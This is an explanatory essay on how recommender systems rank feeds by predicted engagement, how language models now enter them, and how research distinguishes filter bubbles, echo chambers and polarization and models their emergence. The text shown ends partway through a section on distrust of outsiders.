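# The collective effects of recommender systems, and what they teach about language models

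## How recommender systems work and what makes an effect emergent

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond to them. These systems fill the home screens of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, X and LinkedIn, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made them central to their products only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

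Critics have blamed recommender systems for effects that nobody designed, especially echo chambers, political polarization and the spread of misinformation. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite this history as a warning about more capable systems. Whether the blame is fair and the warning applies to those systems depends a good deal on what recommender systems compute.

A recommender system mostly predicts engagement, which means measured responses such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A company would rather know whether a given post makes a person more likely to be a satisfied customer who views ads next year, but it has no good way to trace such a distant result to one post. A like or a swipe comes within seconds, and every post on the screen gets some response, even if the person only scrolls past. The company therefore uses engagement as a stand-in for what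 it wants, and its choice of measure can affect what people upload. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected viewing time.

The predictions are also poor, at least for any one person. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5 in 100. He thinks the systems' power comes from being far more accurate in the aggregate, at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a scattered minority.

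### Three ways a post can travel

Suppose a woman films a flooded street and posts the video. Narayanan distinguishes three ways it could reach other people. Under the subscription model, the video goes to all her followers and no one else. Facebook and Twitter worked this way in the 2000s, before either had a button for sharing other people's posts.

That button created the network model. Her followers can now reshare the video to their own followers, who can reshare it again, creating a cascade. Cascades are hard to predict. Narayanan simulated two on the same network, with every user equally likely to reshare. By chance alone, one reached far more people than the other, in a different part of the network.

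Under the algorithmic model, the system shows the video to whichever users it predicts will respond, perhaps people who have watched other flood videos or who live nearby. Whether they follow her hardly matters. TikTok's "For You" page comes closest to this model.

Real platforms mix the three. Twitter was almost purely a network until it introduced ranking in 2016, and YouTube combines subscriptions with a large share of algorithmic selection. Even a platform that shows only posts from followed accounts has a reason to rank them, because people stop scrolling before they reach every post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The usual alternative to ranking is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers often use it as the baseline for measuring the effects of ranking, but it has effects of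 its own, since it favors the accounts that post most often.

### Ranking a feed, step by step

Ranking begins when someone opens the app. The system gathers candidate posts, which may be every recent post from the accounts the person follows, a selection from the whole platform, or both. A fast, rough model then cuts this pool to a few hundred or a few thousand, because making a careful prediction for every post would take too long.

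A slower model then estimates the probability that this user will like, reply to, share or otherwise engage with each remaining post, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. One common technique gives every user and every post a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, so that users are near the posts that suit them. Engineers don't have to define what the dimensions mean. If some people reliably enjoy funny videos and others informative ones, training will find that pattern in their behavior even if nobody has labeled the videos as funny or informative.

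Next the system combines the probabilities into one score. Each type of response has a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values it, and the score is the weighted sum:

score(user, post) = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response)

The system sorts the posts by score, usually with some adjustment so that one author or one type of post does not fill the screen. It then logs what the user does, and engineers use those logs in the next round of training, which slightly changes the predictions. The logs contain responses only to posts the system showed, so what it showed in the past affects what it learns from, and a post with an early lead can be shown more because of that lead.

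Engineers once set both the weights and the probability estimates by hand. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, multiplied a hand-written estimate of the user's closeness to the poster by a hand-set value for the type of item, and lowered the result as the item aged. Software now learns the probabilities, and the weights are one of the few things engineers still set by hand.

An example with invented numbers shows how much they can do with it. Post A is a picture of a neighbor's puppy, and Post B is a demand that the town close its library. The system has predicted how likely one user is to like each post or reply to it.

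| Invented example | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if like = 1, reply = 1 | Score if like = 1, reply = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (puppy) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Post B (library) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The puppy post ranks first when replies and likes have equal weight, and the library post ranks first when a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The order flips when a reply is worth five likes. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same, and nobody has decided to favor arguments about libraries. Facebook made a similar change in 2018, when it gave comments and reshares more weight, and the effects are still disputed.

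### Feeds in 2026

The large platforms still follow this outline. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook gathers posts from a user's friends, pages and groups, narrows them to about 500 with a lightweight model, predicts the user's responses to each, and sorts them by score. The predictions include the chance that the user will scroll straight past a post, and the inputs are as detailed as the number of times in the past week that the user has skipped quickly over the same friend's posts. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, picks posts from accounts that the user does not follow.

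X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed more. The May 2026 notes to its published code list fifteen responses that X predicts for each post. Eleven count in the post's favor, including likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking at it. The other four count against it: marking the post "not interested," muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. The final score is the weighted sum given above.

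In August the company released the weights and much more of the code, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. A reply thus had ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the last column of the invented example. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) adds a weight of 20 for copying a post's link to send elsewhere, and explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities and are not points for each action taken. So if the system puts the chance of a report at 1 in 1,000, the post loses only 0.234, about what a 47% chance of a like would add.

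None of these numbers is stable. By user Peter Mick's reading of successive code releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September.

The larger change of the past two years is the use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, in recommender systems. X adapted the code for its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. The ranking model takes in a user's engagement history and a set of candidate posts, and outputs probabilities of likes, replies and other actions instead of text.

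LinkedIn has gone further in one respect by using a language model to read posts. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how the company adapted Meta's LLaMA 3 to turn the text of posts and member profiles into positions in a shared space. The system uses these positions to pick 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds. In the published version, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) reported that the system raised engagement substantially in a live test, with marked gains among newer members, who often have few connections.

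A separate model then ranks the candidates. According to VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*, it treats more than a thousand of a member's past interactions as one sequence and predicts what should come next. Software Engineering Daily (2026) compared this to a language model predicting the next piece of a sentence.

In these cases the new models replaced the part of the system that makes predictions, but the goal was still engagement. X still adds up weighted probabilities of engagement, and LinkedIn still judged its new system by whether members engaged more. Findings about older feeds therefore remain relevant to the feeds of 2026, although a better predictor of engagement could make any side effect of pursuing it larger or smaller. The European Commission evidently considers the effect of the new models an open question. In January 2026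 it extended an investigation of X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* quotes the Commission as saying that the investigation includes the impact of the switch to a Grok-based system.

### Training a language model

A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on trillions of tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may continue a question with another question, as ordinary text sometimes does.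 Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers.

The next stage is preference training. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater, or another model following written instructions, picks the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Users' ratings can also enter at this stage. Chatbot apps have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two answers and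 ask which is better. A company may use these ratings only to monitor quality, or it may add them to the judgments of its paid raters. If it adds them, it is training the model on its customers' measured responses.

### When an effect is emergent

In the ranking step at X, the predicted responses to one candidate post do not depend on the other candidates, and the score refers to one viewer at a time. Nothing in the formula mentions the electorate, the quality of public debate or the distance between two political camps. If ranking does affect such things, it does so by another path, and the usual word for the result is emergent. Narayanan uses it for behavior that arises from the parts of a complex system in nonlinear and often unpredictable ways. A stricter definition makes it easier to sort cases. An effect of a recommender system is emergent if it passes three tests:

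1. It belongs to a population of users, and no single user has it.
2. It was not in the objective. Nobody wrote it into the score or added it by some other rule.
3. Nobody could see it by looking at one recommendation.

A traffic jam on an open highway passes all three, with drivers in place of users. One driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes a little more, and cars farther back come to a standstill. The jam is a property of the stream of cars. Every driver was trying to get home, and a passenger watching one car slow down would learn nothing about the standstill a mile behind. Adding capacity doesn't reliably help either, since a new road can slow traffic across the whole network.

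A single bad recommendation is a failure, but not an emergent effect. If a system shows a diet video to a girl recovering from an eating disorder, the harm may be grave and unintended, but it happened to one person and a screenshot would prove it. An emergent effect lies in the pattern that thousands of recommendations form. For example, some Black users of Netflix complained that the service was showing them thumbnails of minor Black characters in films with mostly white casts. Netflix replied that it does not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because viewing history correlates with race, and a system that personalizes by viewing history can end up sorting users by race. Each thumbnail alone looks like an odd choice of picture, so users can see the sorting only when they compare screens.

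A deliberate bias fails to count as emergent for a different reason. If a company multiplies the score of its owner's posts, the effect spreads over the whole population and may be invisible in any one feed, but somebody specified it. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. He finds the newer code less transparent than it may seem, now that a trained model controls the selection. A bias inside such a model would be in its learned numbers instead of a line of code, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether someone had put it there or whether it had grown out of users' behavior.

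Calling an effect "emergent" describes where it came from but doesn't settle who is responsible for it. A company that discovers a harmful pattern, understands it and leaves the weights alone did not design the pattern, but it can no longer call it an accident. Whether people or algorithms cause the troubles of social media often can't be answered as an either-or question. A traffic jam is not a property of the road or of any one driver, and Narayanan argues that many of the ills of social media likewise come from the interaction between people and algorithms.

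Emergent effects can also be far out of proportion to their causes. In another of Narayanan's simulations, a platform makes users slightly less likely to see a particular post. A 10% reduction barely changes how many people the post reaches, but a 20% reduction cuts its reach to a tenth, because the cascade dies out before it leaves the poster's own circle. The figures come from a simplified model, and Narayanan warns against taking their exact values seriously, but they illustrate why nobody can work out the collective result by scaling up the change to one feed.

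This also makes these effects hard to measure. Platforms normally test a change by giving it to a random set of users and comparing them with everyone else, which works only if one group's behavior doesn't affect the other. A coarser public debate would reach both groups, so the comparison would show little or no difference between them. A company could instead change the ranking for entire regions and compare those, so Narayanan's conclusion that such harms are impossible to measure even in theory is too strong. But comparing regions would miss effects that spread across them, such as effects on a national election.

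## Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarization told apart

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an echo chamber, a filter bubble or polarization, the best-known examples of collective effects of ranking, and they need to agree before they can measure them. Journalists and quite a few scholars use the three terms almost interchangeably. But a person can be in a filter bubble without belonging to an echo chamber, and two parties can grow to hate each other while reading the same newspapers. The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one problem may worsen another.

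### Sunstein's Daily Me and Pariser's bubble

In *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) worried about people who watch highlights of only their own teams and read only the opinion columns they agree with. He called this the "Daily Me," a term from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT for a news package whose reader picks every part in advance. Sunstein feared that the Daily Me would become an "echo chamber" for views people already held (p. 65, cited in *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review).

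Recommender systems had almost no part in Sunstein's argument, in which readers mostly did the filtering themselves. His essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, listed services such as Zatso, which let people choose the subjects of a personal newscast. The nearest thing on the list to a modern feed was TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programs. He later gave a large role to companies like Facebook that sort people into like-minded groups, as in *A prison of our own design* (2017).

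Sunstein feared such groups because of group polarization, the tendency of people who discuss an issue to end up more extreme in the direction they already leaned. For example, moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after discussion. He gives two explanations. One is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose five people who lean toward a tax cut each know three arguments for it and one against, all different. After they share them, each knows fifteen arguments for the cut and five against, so the surplus in favor has grown from two to ten. The other is that people want the group to think well of them, so they shift toward its dominant view. Group polarization can also have good results. Sunstein thinks it probably fueled the antislavery and civil rights movements.

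He proposed exposing people to opposing views, for example by having a liberal magazine's website link to a conservative one, and vice versa. In a later interview published by Harvard Law School, he declined to say that people are now more isolated from diverse views, though he said many like to isolate themselves.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser blamed the software rather than the reader, warning that personalization creates "a unique universe of information for all of us." But in a 2026 literature review, *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues point out that he used the phrase for several worries, including fewer lucky discoveries, stronger confirmation bias, and too much news about sex, power and gossip. Too much gossip isn't a narrowing of opinion, since everyone's feed could fill with the same gossip.

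The useful part of Pariser's idea is a narrowing of what one person sees, caused by personalization. Both the narrowing and that cause are necessary. If a conservative follows only conservative accounts and reads their posts newest first, her feed is narrowed by her own choices, not by personalization. Researchers call this selective exposure.

### Missing voices and discredited ones

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) that Sunstein and Pariser both mainly described people who don't hear other views, and that people who hear the other side but refuse to believe it have a different problem.

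Nguyen calls the first problem an epistemic bubble, a network that covers the relevant sources inadequately because it leaves some of them out. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that technology creates. Choosing friends or moving to a like-minded neighborhood can also create an epistemic bubble. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism. This could happen even though none of the professors did anything wrong, because the fault is in the network's coverage.

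Bubbles also inflate confidence. If someone picks her advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet, their unanimous praise for it is very little evidence that it works, but it can easily feel like confirmation.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other much more than they trust outsiders. The community creates this gap by discrediting outsiders and building up the authority of insiders. Members must share some core beliefs, including reasons to distrust everyone else. He adapts the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh and concluded that his steady attacks on the mainstream media insulated his listeners from rebuttal.

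An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly believe one another and discount outsiders, though they may well hear plenty from outside. Nguyen adds that every plausible real case he has met also has a way of turning disagreement into support for the group's beliefs. In one version, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, leaders tell members in advance what outsiders will say.

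An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A woman gives odds of 9 to 1 that a rumor is true, and then a newspaper denies it. If she thinks the paper would deny 90% of false rumors and only 10% of true ones, the denial should cut her odds by a factor of nine, to even. But if her group has persuaded her that the press denies all such rumors, true or false, the denial carries no information and her odds stay at 9 to 1. If she believes the press is twice as likely to deny a true rumor as a false one, because it has something to hide, the denial raises her odds to 18 to 1. Her trust in whoever predicted the denial probably rises too.

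Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizzeria housed a child sex trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Other members of his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

This is why Nguyen thinks exposure to outside views, the natural cure for a bubble, is useless or harmful against an echo chamber. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning, because it relies heavily on one study of conservative media that was a decade old when he wrote. Field experiments have since tested what exposure does.

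### Three kinds of polarization

Group polarization happens within one group, while the polarization people complain about in politics is a gap between groups. That gap comes in at least three kinds.

Ideological polarization is how far apart people's positions are on issues such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the two sides are.

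Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. A survey asks people to rate each party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, then average the differences. Someone who rates her own party 70 and the other 45 has a gap of 25. Subtraction helps correct for people who rate everything coldly, but the gap doesn't show which rating changed. It grows by ten degrees whether she warms to her own party by ten or cools toward the other by ten. The wording of the question also matters, because people may loathe a party's politicians but get on well with neighbors who vote for it. In a country with six parties, researchers also have to decide which ones count as the other side.

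The three kinds of polarization can change independently. For example, if two parties' supporters average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale of views about taxes, each side could come to believe the other is more extreme, and like it less, without anyone's views changing.

| Invented country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological gap (real positions, 0–10 scale) | 2 | 2 |
| Perceived gap (own side's real position to where people place the other side) | 3 | 5 |
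| Affective gap (thermometer degrees) | 25 | 50 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the country had become far more polarized, or that it had not polarized at all.

Researchers also measure dislike without thermometer ratings. Sablik (2017), in *Echo Chamber Dot Com*, mentions a study of American parents. In 1960 they were much more likely to object to a child marrying someone of another race than someone from another party, and by 2010 the reverse was true. Declining racial prejudice could account for some of this reversal.

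Not all of these conditions could be emergent in the strict sense, since a filter bubble belongs to one person. An echo chamber belongs to a group, but Nguyen thinks someone probably creates or maintains it on purpose, because controlling whom people trust is a form of power. Polarization is the best candidate because it describes the distance between two groups' views, not how extreme one person's views are. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as an emergent outcome of the whole system.

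### Three hard cases

A man who reads the other party's posts every day and despises the party more each month is not in a filter bubble in the ordinary sense, but his thermometer gap is widening. He is also in an echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, if his own side has taught him that its opponents lie and he takes each post as further proof. More posts won't help him then, but an outsider he comes to trust might. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, a young white nationalist radio star raised by a neo-Nazi father. Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners, and Black eventually gave up the movement and spent years rebuilding his beliefs. This is only one case, and Nguyen admits he doesn't know how to produce such trust reliably.

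The man may instead be seeing only the other side's most obnoxious members. In that case he does lack exposure to its ordinary voters, and a fairer sample could help him. A useful test is whether he would listen to a reasonable opponent if he met one.

An echo chamber discredits people merely for being outsiders. Members of a vaccine research forum may agree on basic points, trust one another and dismiss cranks as a class, but the forum is not an echo chamber if they dismiss the cranks for their record and would listen to a competent critic from outside. Such a forum is not an epistemic bubble either, because no relevant voice is missing, and it needs no remedy. Nguyen treats support for sexual orientation conversion therapy as enough to discredit a person on social and moral questions, and he argues that nobody could get by without such shortcuts.

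But members of both groups would describe themselves the same way. Nguyen observes that an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany would have been right to think most people around him were corrupt and untrustworthy. So one can't identify an echo chamber from its structure alone. Somebody has to judge whether the distrust is deserved, and people who disagree about vaccines will disagree about that too. Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment here, since Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form in some academic subdisciplines.

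A third user's feed shows her one party's views because the system has learned that she clicks on them, but her friends support different parties and argue about politics over dinner. She is in a filter bubble on that platform but not in an epistemic bubble overall, because her friends supply the views her feed leaves out. Nothing suggests that she is in an echo chamber. If she wants a more varied feed, changing her settings or following a few new accounts would be enough. If her friends never discussed politics, their differing views would do much less to make up for what her feed leaves out.

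### Why studies disagree

A researcher who examined only this woman's feed would report a filter bubble, but one who asked about everything she reads and everyone she talks to would not. Much of the published disagreement is between studies that differ in this way.

Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies of filter bubbles and found that the studies used the term for three different things. Some studies measure what the system shows, as when Michiels and colleagues compared the variety of topics and politics in the recommendations of two news sites. Others measure what users do with the recommendations, such as which items they click. A third group examines what users want, and whether their preferences harden or shift over time. A user who opens only the football stories in a varied feed is in a bubble by the measure of behavior but not by the measure of exposure. Albert and colleagues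 chose studies to cover the range of approaches, so their sample can't show how common each approach is.

Research on echo chambers has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*. They count 69 that support the existence of echo chambers on social media, 34 with mixed results and 25 with little or no support, which adds up to 128 rather than 129.

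The results depend heavily on method. In 78 of the studies, researchers analyzed records of behavior on platforms. Typically they collected follows, likes or shares, mapped who was connected to whom, and used an algorithm to find clusters. If people in a cluster had similar politics, it could count as an echo chamber. These studies usually find echo chambers. Another 20 studies were surveys, most of which asked about all the media a person uses. The surveys tend to find that people do encounter opposing views. Hartmann and colleagues say in one place that the ten experiments mostly found echo chambers, and in another that the experiments were evenly divided.

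Each method is biased toward the result it usually produces. Platform records overrepresent the most active and partisan users. Survey respondents may exaggerate how open they are to other opinions. The tally of 69 to 25 is a poor guide to the truth because it partly reflects how many researchers chose network analysis. Journals' preference for positive findings may have skewed the tally further.

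The United States accounts for 54 of the studies, Italy for 10, Britain for 8 and Germany for 6. Studies from the United States and Britain support the existence of echo chambers more often than those from Germany, France or the Netherlands. This comparison is weak, because France and the Netherlands have only four studies each, but it is plausible. A clustering algorithm will easily find two clusters in a country already divided into two camps, and that division may predate social media. Most of the work covers Twitter and Facebook, where data used to be easier to get, and very little covers TikTok, where recommendation matters most.

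Hartmann and colleagues treat echo chambers and filter bubbles as a single concept, and they report that hardly any of the 129 studies measure distrust of outsiders. Nguyen had already objected to merging the two concepts. James Nelson and James Webster, for instance, argued against the existence of echo chambers by showing that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. In Nguyen's view, this is evidence only against filter bubbles, since an echo chamber can survive any amount of contact with the other side.

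Even a single group of people on a single platform can give opposite answers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of members of the Catalan parliament on Twitter, which found separate communities in the network of their relations but not in the network of their retweets. A common measure, the E-I index, shows how that can happen:

E-I index = (ties across groups − ties within groups) / (all ties)

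The index runs from −1, when every tie stays inside a group, to +1, when every tie crosses between groups. As an invented example, suppose that 90 of every 100 follows in a parliament are between members of the same party. The index is (10 − 90) / 100, or −0.8, and most researchers would call that an echo chamber. If 55 of every 100 retweets stay within a party, the index for retweets is −0.1, and most researchers would call that an open conversation. Neither number measures whether the politicians trust anyone in another party. The index counts sharing an opponent's post as a tie across groups, whether the politician agrees with the post or is ridiculing it.

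## How online groups become insulated

If 90 of every 100 follows in a network stay within one party, the network is divided, but we can't tell from that figure how it became so. Researchers have proposed at least six mechanisms. People connect with others like themselves, read what they already agree with, come to resemble their contacts, drop the contacts who annoy them, accept the accounts a platform suggests, and learn to distrust outsiders. Only the account suggestions need an algorithm, and the other five can operate even with a purely chronological feed, although a recommender system may strengthen or weaken any of them.

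### Choosing people and choosing news

Homophily is the tendency to form ties with people similar to oneself. On social media it is hard to separate from selective exposure, the preference for agreeable information, because following a person means receiving their posts. A farmer who follows other farmers for advice about tractors may end up with one-sided political news without looking for it.

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, trace selective exposure to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People avoid information likely to cause it. Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers*, distinguish avoiding challenges to one's beliefs from seeking reinforcement of them, and look for both habits among 1.2 million Facebook users who engaged with science or conspiracy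 news. The two habits call for different responses, because someone who only seeks reinforcement may still read an opposing article that turns up in her feed, while someone who avoids challenges will scroll past it.

The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the earlier research. In laboratory experiments, people consistently prefer information that fits their views, especially about politics, but survey results are inconsistent. Records of what people read online suggest that selective exposure is mostly limited to a minority who account for most of the traffic to partisan sites. One study of Facebook found that the feed's ranking and users' own clicks reduced exposure to opposing views by similar amounts.

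Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2024), in *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, studied the Italian debate about Covid-19 vaccination. They placed only about 0.35% of users in echo chambers, but those users produced nearly a third of the retweets.

### Influence and the limits of tolerance

People also become more like their contacts. It might seem that this would eventually bring everyone to agreement, but it doesn't if people are influenced only by views fairly close to their own. Theorists call this bounded confidence. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, a standard version, everyone holds an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, each person moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed tolerance of their own, which is included in the average:

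new opinion of person i = average of every opinion x_j for which |x_j − x_i| ≤ tolerance

Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and each listens only to people whose opinions are within a tolerance of 0.25. The first two are 0.2 apart, so they both move to their average, 0.2. The other two move to 0.8 in the same way. The pairs are now 0.6 apart, too far to listen to each other, so their opinions stay there permanently.

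With a tolerance of 0.45, the two people in the middle can hear each other across their gap of 0.4:

| Tolerance 0.45 | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| After round 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| After round 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After round 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Persons A and D do not hear each other at first, but B and C draw them both to the middle. The outcome changes abruptly at a tolerance of 0.4. Any tolerance from 0.2 to just under 0.4 produces the same two camps, and any tolerance of 0.4 or more produces agreement. The camps form even though no one in the model dislikes or tries to move away from anyone else.

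Personalization affects this because people can only average the opinions they see. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* describes critics' fear that it removes opposing viewpoints from people's feeds. Suppose our four people would all listen to anyone within 0.45 of their own opinion, but their feeds show them only posts within 0.25. They end up at 0.2 and 0.8, just as they would if they listened only to people within 0.25. A person's effective tolerance is the smaller of the range they will consider and the range their feed shows.

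In this model, personalization can divide people who would listen to a wider range of opinions than their feeds show them, and widening the feed helps only those people. If the four would listen only to opinions within 0.25 of their own, showing them everything would change nothing. *Recommender systems issue polarization in social networks* (Belkin and Madsen, 2025) simulated several feed designs on a larger network and found that personalized recommendations increased polarization by a small but statistically significant amount, even among users who weighed evidence rationally.

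### Unfollowing

In the example above, everyone could always hear everyone within range. On social media, people can also unfollow one person and follow another. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 100 users with 400 follower links and random opinions between −1 and 1. Each user sees the ten latest posts from the accounts they follow. At each step, one user's opinion shifts partway toward the posts within 0.4 of it, and the user then reposts one of them or writes a new post. The user may also unfollow the sender of a post outside that range and follow someone else.

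If users influence each other but never unfollow anyone, the links between them don't change, and opinions may split into camps after a long time. Unfollowing alone changes nobody's mind, but like-minded users slowly cluster. When both influence and unfollowing are fairly strong, separate groups, each uniform in opinion, form about ten times as fast as when either is weak. The two processes reinforce each other. A user who drifts toward one camp finds more of the other camp's posts intolerable, and once he unfollows their senders, the remaining posts move him further toward his own side.

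Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a replacement for an unfollowed account: at random, from people whose posts had been reposted onto the user's screen, or from strangers who had recently posted something the user would agree with. The third method imitates a platform's suggestions. All three led to much the same end state, but the third got there more than twice as fast. Choosing from reposts doubled the number of closed triangles, in which a user hears from a source both directly and through a shared contact, so one opinion can seem to come from two people.

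The team then compared the model with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted one another about the 2010 American midterm elections. They stopped the simulation when it was as divided as the real network, and found a similar share of closed triangles and pattern of near and distant opinions. This is a mild test, because they had first adjusted the tolerance and the strength of influence to fit the data. If the simulation keeps running, it always ends with no links between camps, whereas the real network still had some. Even without the model, the Twitter data show that a network can divide without a ranked feed, because Twitter did not rank its feed in 2010.

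### Leaving the group

People in forums and group chats often leave the whole group rather than drop one member. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) models this by adapting the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In Schelling's model, residents who want only about 30% of their neighbors to be like them still end up almost completely segregated.

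Törnberg puts 2,000 simulated users into 20 communities at random and gives each user one of two opinions, which never changes. A user meets ten random members of her community. If too few of them agree with her, she moves to another community chosen at random. Even when users leave only if at most one of the ten agrees with them, the communities become almost completely sorted by opinion.

Even such a mild requirement can have this effect, as a simple calculation shows. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that at most one of ten people agrees with a given user is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Suppose a few users leave for this reason and the community is then split 70 to 30. The chance is now about 15% for a member of the minority and about 1 in 7,000 for a member of the majority. The minority therefore keeps shrinking, and each departure makes the next more likely.

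Personalization can slow this down. Törnberg finds that under some conditions it reduces segregation, because users who see more like-minded posts feel less outnumbered and stay in mixed communities. In the four-person example, it had the opposite effect. The results differ because people in Törnberg's model can't be persuaded, and disagreement only drives them out. In the bounded-confidence model, hearing a somewhat different view brings people closer, so hiding it keeps them apart.

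To see whether people leave for this reason, Törnberg examined comments from 2007 to 2015 on r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that began as a fairly mixed group and became a hub of the online "manosphere." Users whose language was further from the group's typical language were more likely to leave. This fits the model but doesn't establish that disagreement drove them away, and Törnberg presents it only as an illustration. His title is also slightly overstated, because the users in his model refuse to be nearly alone, even though they don't want a homogeneous community.

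### Suggested accounts and posts

Platforms make recommendations in two main ways. Link-based recommendations use the network, for instance by suggesting friends of friends, while content-based ones use what people post. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) compared the two in *Segregation Before Polarization*, using a bounded-confidence model of 500 users. Each user sees posts from the accounts they follow and up to ten recommended posts, and may replace an account they disagree with with the author of a recommended post they agree with. The link-based system picks posts from people who share many contacts with the user, and the content-based system picks the posts closest to the user's current opinion.

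When influence and unfollowing are about equally strong, link-based suggestions typically split opinions first and the network later. With content-based suggestions, the order tends to reverse, and people sort themselves into like-minded circles while their opinions are still spread out. This is probably because the recommended posts are too close to a user's own view to change it much, but they introduce her to plenty of agreeable accounts to follow. In this case, users isolate themselves earlier, and polarization comes later but is more intense. An opinion survey taken partway through could miss the problem, because the network would already be dividing before the survey showed two camps.

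Without reposting, populations that segregated first still almost always reached agreement, but with it, many ended in lasting camps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that platforms should begin with content-based suggestions and discourage reposts early in a debate, then switch to link-based suggestions once the network starts to harden.

It is too early to act on that advice. In the model, content-based suggestions sometimes had the opposite effect when influence was much stronger than unfollowing, and nobody has yet checked the model against platform data. Zhao and colleagues cite little real-world evidence on suggested accounts, and what they cite is not alarming. Users who accepted Twitter's "Who To Follow" suggestions had networks that were denser but less politically uniform than those formed by users' own endorsements. A ranked feed can also change whom people follow, and a field experiment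 on X, discussed later, found that such changes can last.

### Learning to distrust outsiders

In most of these models, an opinion influences people if it is close enough to their own, whoever holds it, but in an echo chamber its influence depends first on who holds it. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers*, a study of how Americans responded to conservative and liberal news about the pandemic, says that members of an echo chamber regard those who disagree as wrong, misinformed or malevolent.

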